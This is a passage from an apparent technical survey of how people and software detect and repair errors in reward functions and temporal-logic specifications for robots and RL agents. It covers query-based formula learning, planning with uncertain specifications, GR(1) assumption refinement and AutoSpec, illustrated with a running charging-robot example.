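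*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to reading than Booth and colleagues' study, which had people write reward functions. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for the same gridworld, many of them from the earlier study, along with an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. They had to choose the function in each pair that better matched the expert's preferences. When they had only the functions and the ranking, they chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

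Muslimani and colleagues then added a score for how closely each reward function matches the expert's ranking. In their example, a car gets 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer the car to stay parked. The four outcomes (safe trip, risky policy, parked, crash) form six pairs. The function matches the person's preference on five and differs on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With these scores, the practitioners chose the better function 93% to 95% of the time. The improvement came from comparing the function with judgements about behaviour, not from reading it more carefully.

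The 65% here equals the average in Hurley and colleagues' study, but the two numbers measure different things. The practitioners were specialists who only had to say which of two reward functions was better, while the formula readers were mostly novices who had to decide whether a specification had any fault. Since the specialists still got about a third of the answers wrong on an arguably easier question, reward functions are probably not much easier to read than formulas.

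Teaching people how a reward-driven robot behaves is also difficult. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed 39 people demonstrations by such robots and asked them to predict what the robots would do on new maps. Having people explain their reasoning or correct a wrong example made no significant difference to their predictions. They did much better in a world with clear trade-offs than in one where the costs were close together. Narayan used demonstrations partly because earlier work had found that numerical rewards overwhelmed people.

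Without a direct comparison, it isn't obvious whether formulas or reward functions are easier to check. To validate a formula, a reader has to consider every run it permits. Validating a reward function only requires checking the best run, but finding that run means adding up rewards, discounting them and averaging over chance events. On a small map with one obvious route, the reward function might be easier to check. The formula should be easier when the reader's question is about a single prohibition, such as "never on red", because nothing else in the task can outweigh the prohibition.

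Few researchers have tried to measure any of this. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reported that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand reward functions. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans to write each of five specifications in two formal languages and test how well people understand each version. One control is a specification with a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory. Since both versions are formal, the results won't show whether the same readers would have caught the mistake in a reward function.

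## Can software find and repair the errors that readers miss?

Readers often miss an error in a formula because they have to imagine the unwanted run themselves. Given two formulas, a program can search for a run that one accepts and the other rejects, then ask the person about it. This is the best reply to the argument that explicit structure only moves errors, because it could work even if people read formulas badly.

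### Finding a run to ask about

To compare two formulas, a program feeds the same labels to the automata for both and tracks the pair of states they are in. It tries all runs of one step, then all runs of two steps, and so on, until it finds a run that exactly one automaton accepts. There are finitely many pairs of states, so if the search covers them all without finding such a run, the formulas are equivalent. Roy and Huang also describe a version without automata, which rewrites both formulas after each step to express what the rest of the run must satisfy.

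Suppose the charging robot starts on a plain tile and already has the rule "never on red, and on yellow at some point". The table compares the drying rule with three alternatives, only on runs that satisfy the old rule and only if the map allows these moves.

| Rival to the drying rule | Shortest run on which they disagree | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "visit brown at some point" | plain, yellow | a dry robot charges without visiting brown |
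| no extra rule | plain, blue, yellow | the robot charges while wet |
| the future-tense drying rule | plain, yellow, blue | the robot charges while dry, then stops in the water |

If the person accepts "plain, yellow", the program discards "visit brown" and every other candidate that rejects this run. When five demonstrators had a habit of visiting brown, it took four without the habit to outweigh them. Here a single answer is enough to rule out "visit brown", because the learner treats the answer as certain.

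Readers of the robot's first formula had to think of the run "plain, blue, yellow" for themselves. To answer the question about stopping in the water, the person has to decide something they may never have considered.

### How many questions does it take?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used 930 candidates. To identify one of them, a learner needs at least ten yes-or-no answers in the worst case, even if each answer halves the number of remaining candidates, because nine answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. If each answer removed just one candidate, the learner could need 929 answers.

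In practice the number is usually much closer to the lower limit. Roy and Huang's learner needed an average of 16.2 labelled runs when runs could contain any sequence of events, including ten random ones at the start. The average rose from 10.6 for formulas of size 2 to 20.9 for formulas of size 7, and no attempt needed more than 32. Twenty-one answers can distinguish only about two million possibilities. The program generated nearly twice that many formulas for size 7, but many of them were equivalent.

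A person can also say what is wrong with a run. In one of Roy and Huang's examples, a robot has to follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The learner needed 20 labelled runs to find this rule, but only 16 after a hint that a delivery should follow a pickup. Across all their tests, correct hints reduced the number of questions by at most 16%.

In simulated environments, where the program's questions covered only runs that could happen there, the average fell to 12.5. But those questions can't always distinguish the intended formula from others. In a taxi simulation, for example, "deliver the passenger at some point" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" agree on every possible run, because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up, so the learner may return either. In 50 of 80 attempts across the simulated environments, it returned an unintended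 formula that agreed with the intended one on every possible run. Some of these formulas could call for different behaviour from the intended one if someone changed the environment, just as the learned reward in the lava example failed after someone removed a charger.

If the candidate formulas are not limited, questions may never identify the right one. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) studies which formulas a finite set of examples can single out. No finite set can separate "yellow at some point" from every formula of the form "yellow within the first n steps", because n can always exceed the length of the longest example. A learner is therefore guaranteed to finish only if someone has limited the class of formulas and that class contains the right one.

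### Who answers the questions?

Roy and Huang's teacher was a program that never made mistakes. A single mistake permanently removes the right formula, and a person who judges each run correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right and a 44% chance of getting 16 in a row right. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with wrong answers to future work.

People may find it easier to say which of two runs they prefer than to judge whether a single run is acceptable. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people are relatively bad at labelling single runs and make fewer mistakes when comparing two. Its method assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. If someone prefers "plain, yellow" to "brown, blue, yellow", the learner can then discard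 the candidate specification "visit brown", which accepts only the second run, without asking whether either run is acceptable. But a comparison usually gives less information than a label, because someone may prefer one of two acceptable runs just for being shorter. The method therefore uses both kinds of question, and it can ignore a limited number of contradictory answers.

Some older methods also require a judgment on whether a whole formula or automaton is right and, if it isn't, a run that shows why. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) proves that a learner using comparisons and questions of this kind can find exactly the right automaton after a number of questions that grows only polynomially. But people judged whole specifications badly in the reading experiments. Xu and colleagues use an agent instead of people to answer the learner's questions, by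 trying out runs and observing the reward. This can recover the structure of an existing reward but can't reveal that the reward is wrong.

The most encouraging evidence from people comes from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020). The robot performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain. Suppose it assigns a 30% probability to a formula that requires the plate to go on the table before the bowl, and 70% to one that requires only the bowl. Putting down the plate and then the bowl would satisfy both formulas, so the robot would learn nothing from it. The robot therefore puts down the bowl alone and asks whether that was acceptable.

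In the user study, 27 people each gave the robot two demonstrations and answered three questions. The robot then set the table correctly in all three test runs for every participant, but the intended formula was the most probable one for only 16 of the 27. On the harder task, in which some objects were optional and one was forbidden, the intended formula was the most probable for two of six people. The robot could succeed without identifying the formula because it planned for several formulas at once.

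### Acting before the formula is settled

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes this kind of planning. One of its criteria, minimum regret, adds the probabilities of the formulas that a run satisfies and subtracts the probabilities of those it violates. In the example with the plate and the bowl, putting down the bowl alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Putting down the plate first scores 1, so the robot does that when nobody is there to ask.

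One test of the method used the dinner table with eight objects and 25 candidate formulas learned from 30 demonstrations. The correct formula was only the fourth most probable. The most probable one left out a requirement about order.

| Formulas the planner used | Runs with a violation, out of 20,000 | Different orders of placing the objects |
|---|---|---|
| the most probable | 10,080 | 10,215 |
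| the three most probable | 13 | 4,882 |
| the four most probable | 5 | 4,253 |
| all 25, with minimum regret | 3 | 1,962 |

Planning with the three most probable formulas prevented nearly all the violations, although the correct formula wasn't among them. Presumably another of the three contained the missing requirement. This approach can also be too restrictive. The most cautious robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct ways to set the table. That is usually a much less serious problem than breaking a rule in half of all runs.

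This approach would also help the charging robot. If it is unsure whether the rule is "dry off before charging" or "visit brown", it can do both. On a map without water or brown tiles, it can still satisfy the drying rule and charge, whereas a robot that had settled on "visit brown" would have no plan.

But minimum regret weights formulas only by their probability, not by how bad it would be to violate them. When formulas conflict, it favors the greater total probability, so a more probable rule about tidiness could override a 10% chance that a tile is lava. It also can't protect against an error that all the candidates share.

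### Impossible tasks and missing assumptions

Software can also find certain faults in a single formula. The simplest is a contradiction, which no run can satisfy, so the formula's automaton has no path to an accepting state. A formula can also be satisfiable but unachievable, meaning that some behaviour of the environment defeats every controller. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) start from such a behaviour, called a counter-strategy, and look for an assumption that would rule it out.

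In their example, users can send the signals "request" and "clear", and a controller answers with "grant" and "valid". The controller must eventually grant every request, but must not send "grant" right after a "clear" or another "grant". It must also keep "valid" off whenever "clear" is on, and turn "grant" and "valid" on together again and again. Users can make these requirements impossible to meet by keeping "clear" on forever.

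The program first proposes the assumption that "request" is sometimes off. This excludes the counter-strategy the program found, in which both signals stayed on, but users can still keep "clear" on. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) continue this example in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*. An existing method adds the assumption that "clear" is repeatedly off, finds that this isn't enough, and then adds the assumption that whenever "valid" is off, "clear" is off at the next step. The second assumption is enough on its own, so the first restricts users unnecessarily. Cavezza and colleagues' program removes redundant assumptions as it searches.

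The shortest repair may still be false. The controller decides when "valid" is off, so the new assumption means that users never send "clear" straight after the controller turns "valid" off. Users can still do so, and if they do, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the controller's behaviour. The mistake has then moved from the original formula, which software could report as impossible for any controller to satisfy, to an assumption about users that software can't recognise as false.

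Alur and colleagues exclude assumptions that contradict existing ones, because these would make any goal trivially achievable. They leave the user to confirm that a repair matches what the designer intended. Checking one short assumption is easier than checking a whole specification. But the program considers only assumptions that have certain forms and use signals the user selects, so its suggestions may not include a true assumption.

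### Making a coarse formula more precise

An agent may fail to learn a task because the task's specification gives too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that looks for the part of the task where the agent fails and changes the specification there. It can shrink the target region or the region that counts as safe, add a waypoint, narrow the region from which the agent starts that part, or send the agent through another region already mentioned in the task.

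In one test, the goal region included a room from which the agent couldn't escape. AutoSpec removed that room from the region, and the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%. But the method needs some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that never got through certain parts of the task, it couldn't refine those parts.

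AutoSpec guarantees that any run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. It can therefore remove runs but never add any, so it can't repair a specification that is too strict. The runs it removes aren't necessarily the ones the person would reject, because it bases its changes on what is difficult for the agent.

Suppose the charging robot has no drying rule and its successful runs go straight through the water. AutoSpec adds a waypoint by drawing a region around the midpoints of the successful runs, so the waypoint could be in the water. The new specification would reject every dry route. If the map had no brown tile, every run the new specification accepted would end with the robot wet on the charger. The guarantee would still hold, because the original formula accepted those runs too.

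### What passes every check

Each of these methods detects a real kind of error, but the repair can go wrong in its own way.

| Method | What it detects | How the repair can depart from intent |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction check | no run satisfies the formula | someone drops a requirement that the person wanted |
| achievability check | the environment can force a failure | the added assumption is false |
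| vacuity check | the agent satisfies a rule without triggering it | retraining sends the agent into a situation it should avoid |
| automatic refinement | the agent rarely completes the task | the new formula rejects good runs and keeps bad ones |
| distinguishing run | two candidates call for different behaviour | a wrong answer removes the right formula |

The robot's first formula, "never on red, and on yellow at some point", passes every single-formula check in the table. It contains no contradiction, the robot can achieve it, and it has no "if … then" to satisfy vacuously. But it lacks the drying rule. A question about "plain, blue, yellow" would expose the error, but the program asks it only if another candidate formula rejects that run.

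Language models can supply the rival formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026), which translates English requirements into LTL, encountered requirements with several plausible translations that weren't equivalent. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a program that finds runs on which such translations disagree. Panels of language models then judge the runs in place of the user. But the panels compare each run with the written requirement, so they have no basis for enforcing a drying rule that the writer forgot to mention. If all the candidate formulas are equivalent and contain the same mistake, the program finds no run for the panels to judge, and the faulty formula passes.

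Missing propositions are harder still. Without the word "blue", the learner can't tell "brown, blue, yellow" from "brown, plain, yellow". A person who watches a video of the first run will see the water and reject it, and the learner will then wrongly reject the second run as well. Asking about both runs would expose the contradiction. But after one answer, all the remaining candidates agree about that sequence of labels, so a search for disagreements never asks about it again. To find the missing proposition, someone would have to repeat the same question in different surroundings.

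### Reward learners can ask questions too

Asking questions doesn't require logic. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to carry coffee past a laptop. The demonstrators keep the cup upright every time, but their distance from the laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if people were controlling them. It then says that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, targeted requests led to more accurate rewards than random ones.

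This method can miss an error that comparing formulas would catch. If every demonstrator visits brown out of habit, the feature "visited brown" doesn't vary, so the robot will probably conclude that people were controlling that feature and won't ask about it. A formula learner with both "visit brown" and the drying rule among its candidates would ask about "plain, yellow". However, this advantage comes from comparing behaviour rather than from logic. Shah and colleagues cite reward learners, going back to 2017, that choose pairs of runs for a person to compare. Such a learner could show one dry robot going straight to the charger and another detouring through brown. It would still need the right features, which Merker and colleagues assume are available.

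A learner choosing between logical formulas can stop asking questions once a program has shown that all the remaining formulas agree on every run. A reward's weights can take any value, so a learner can only narrow them down. If a lava penalty lies between 0 and 100, seven well-chosen comparisons can reduce that range to about 0.8. But in the lava example, the threshold between a penalty that was too small and one that was large enough was about 2.5. If the remaining range included that threshold, the learner still wouldn't know whether the true penalty was large enough. The formula "never on red" has no such threshold, although formulas with adjustable numbers, such as "stay at least d metres from the wall", do.
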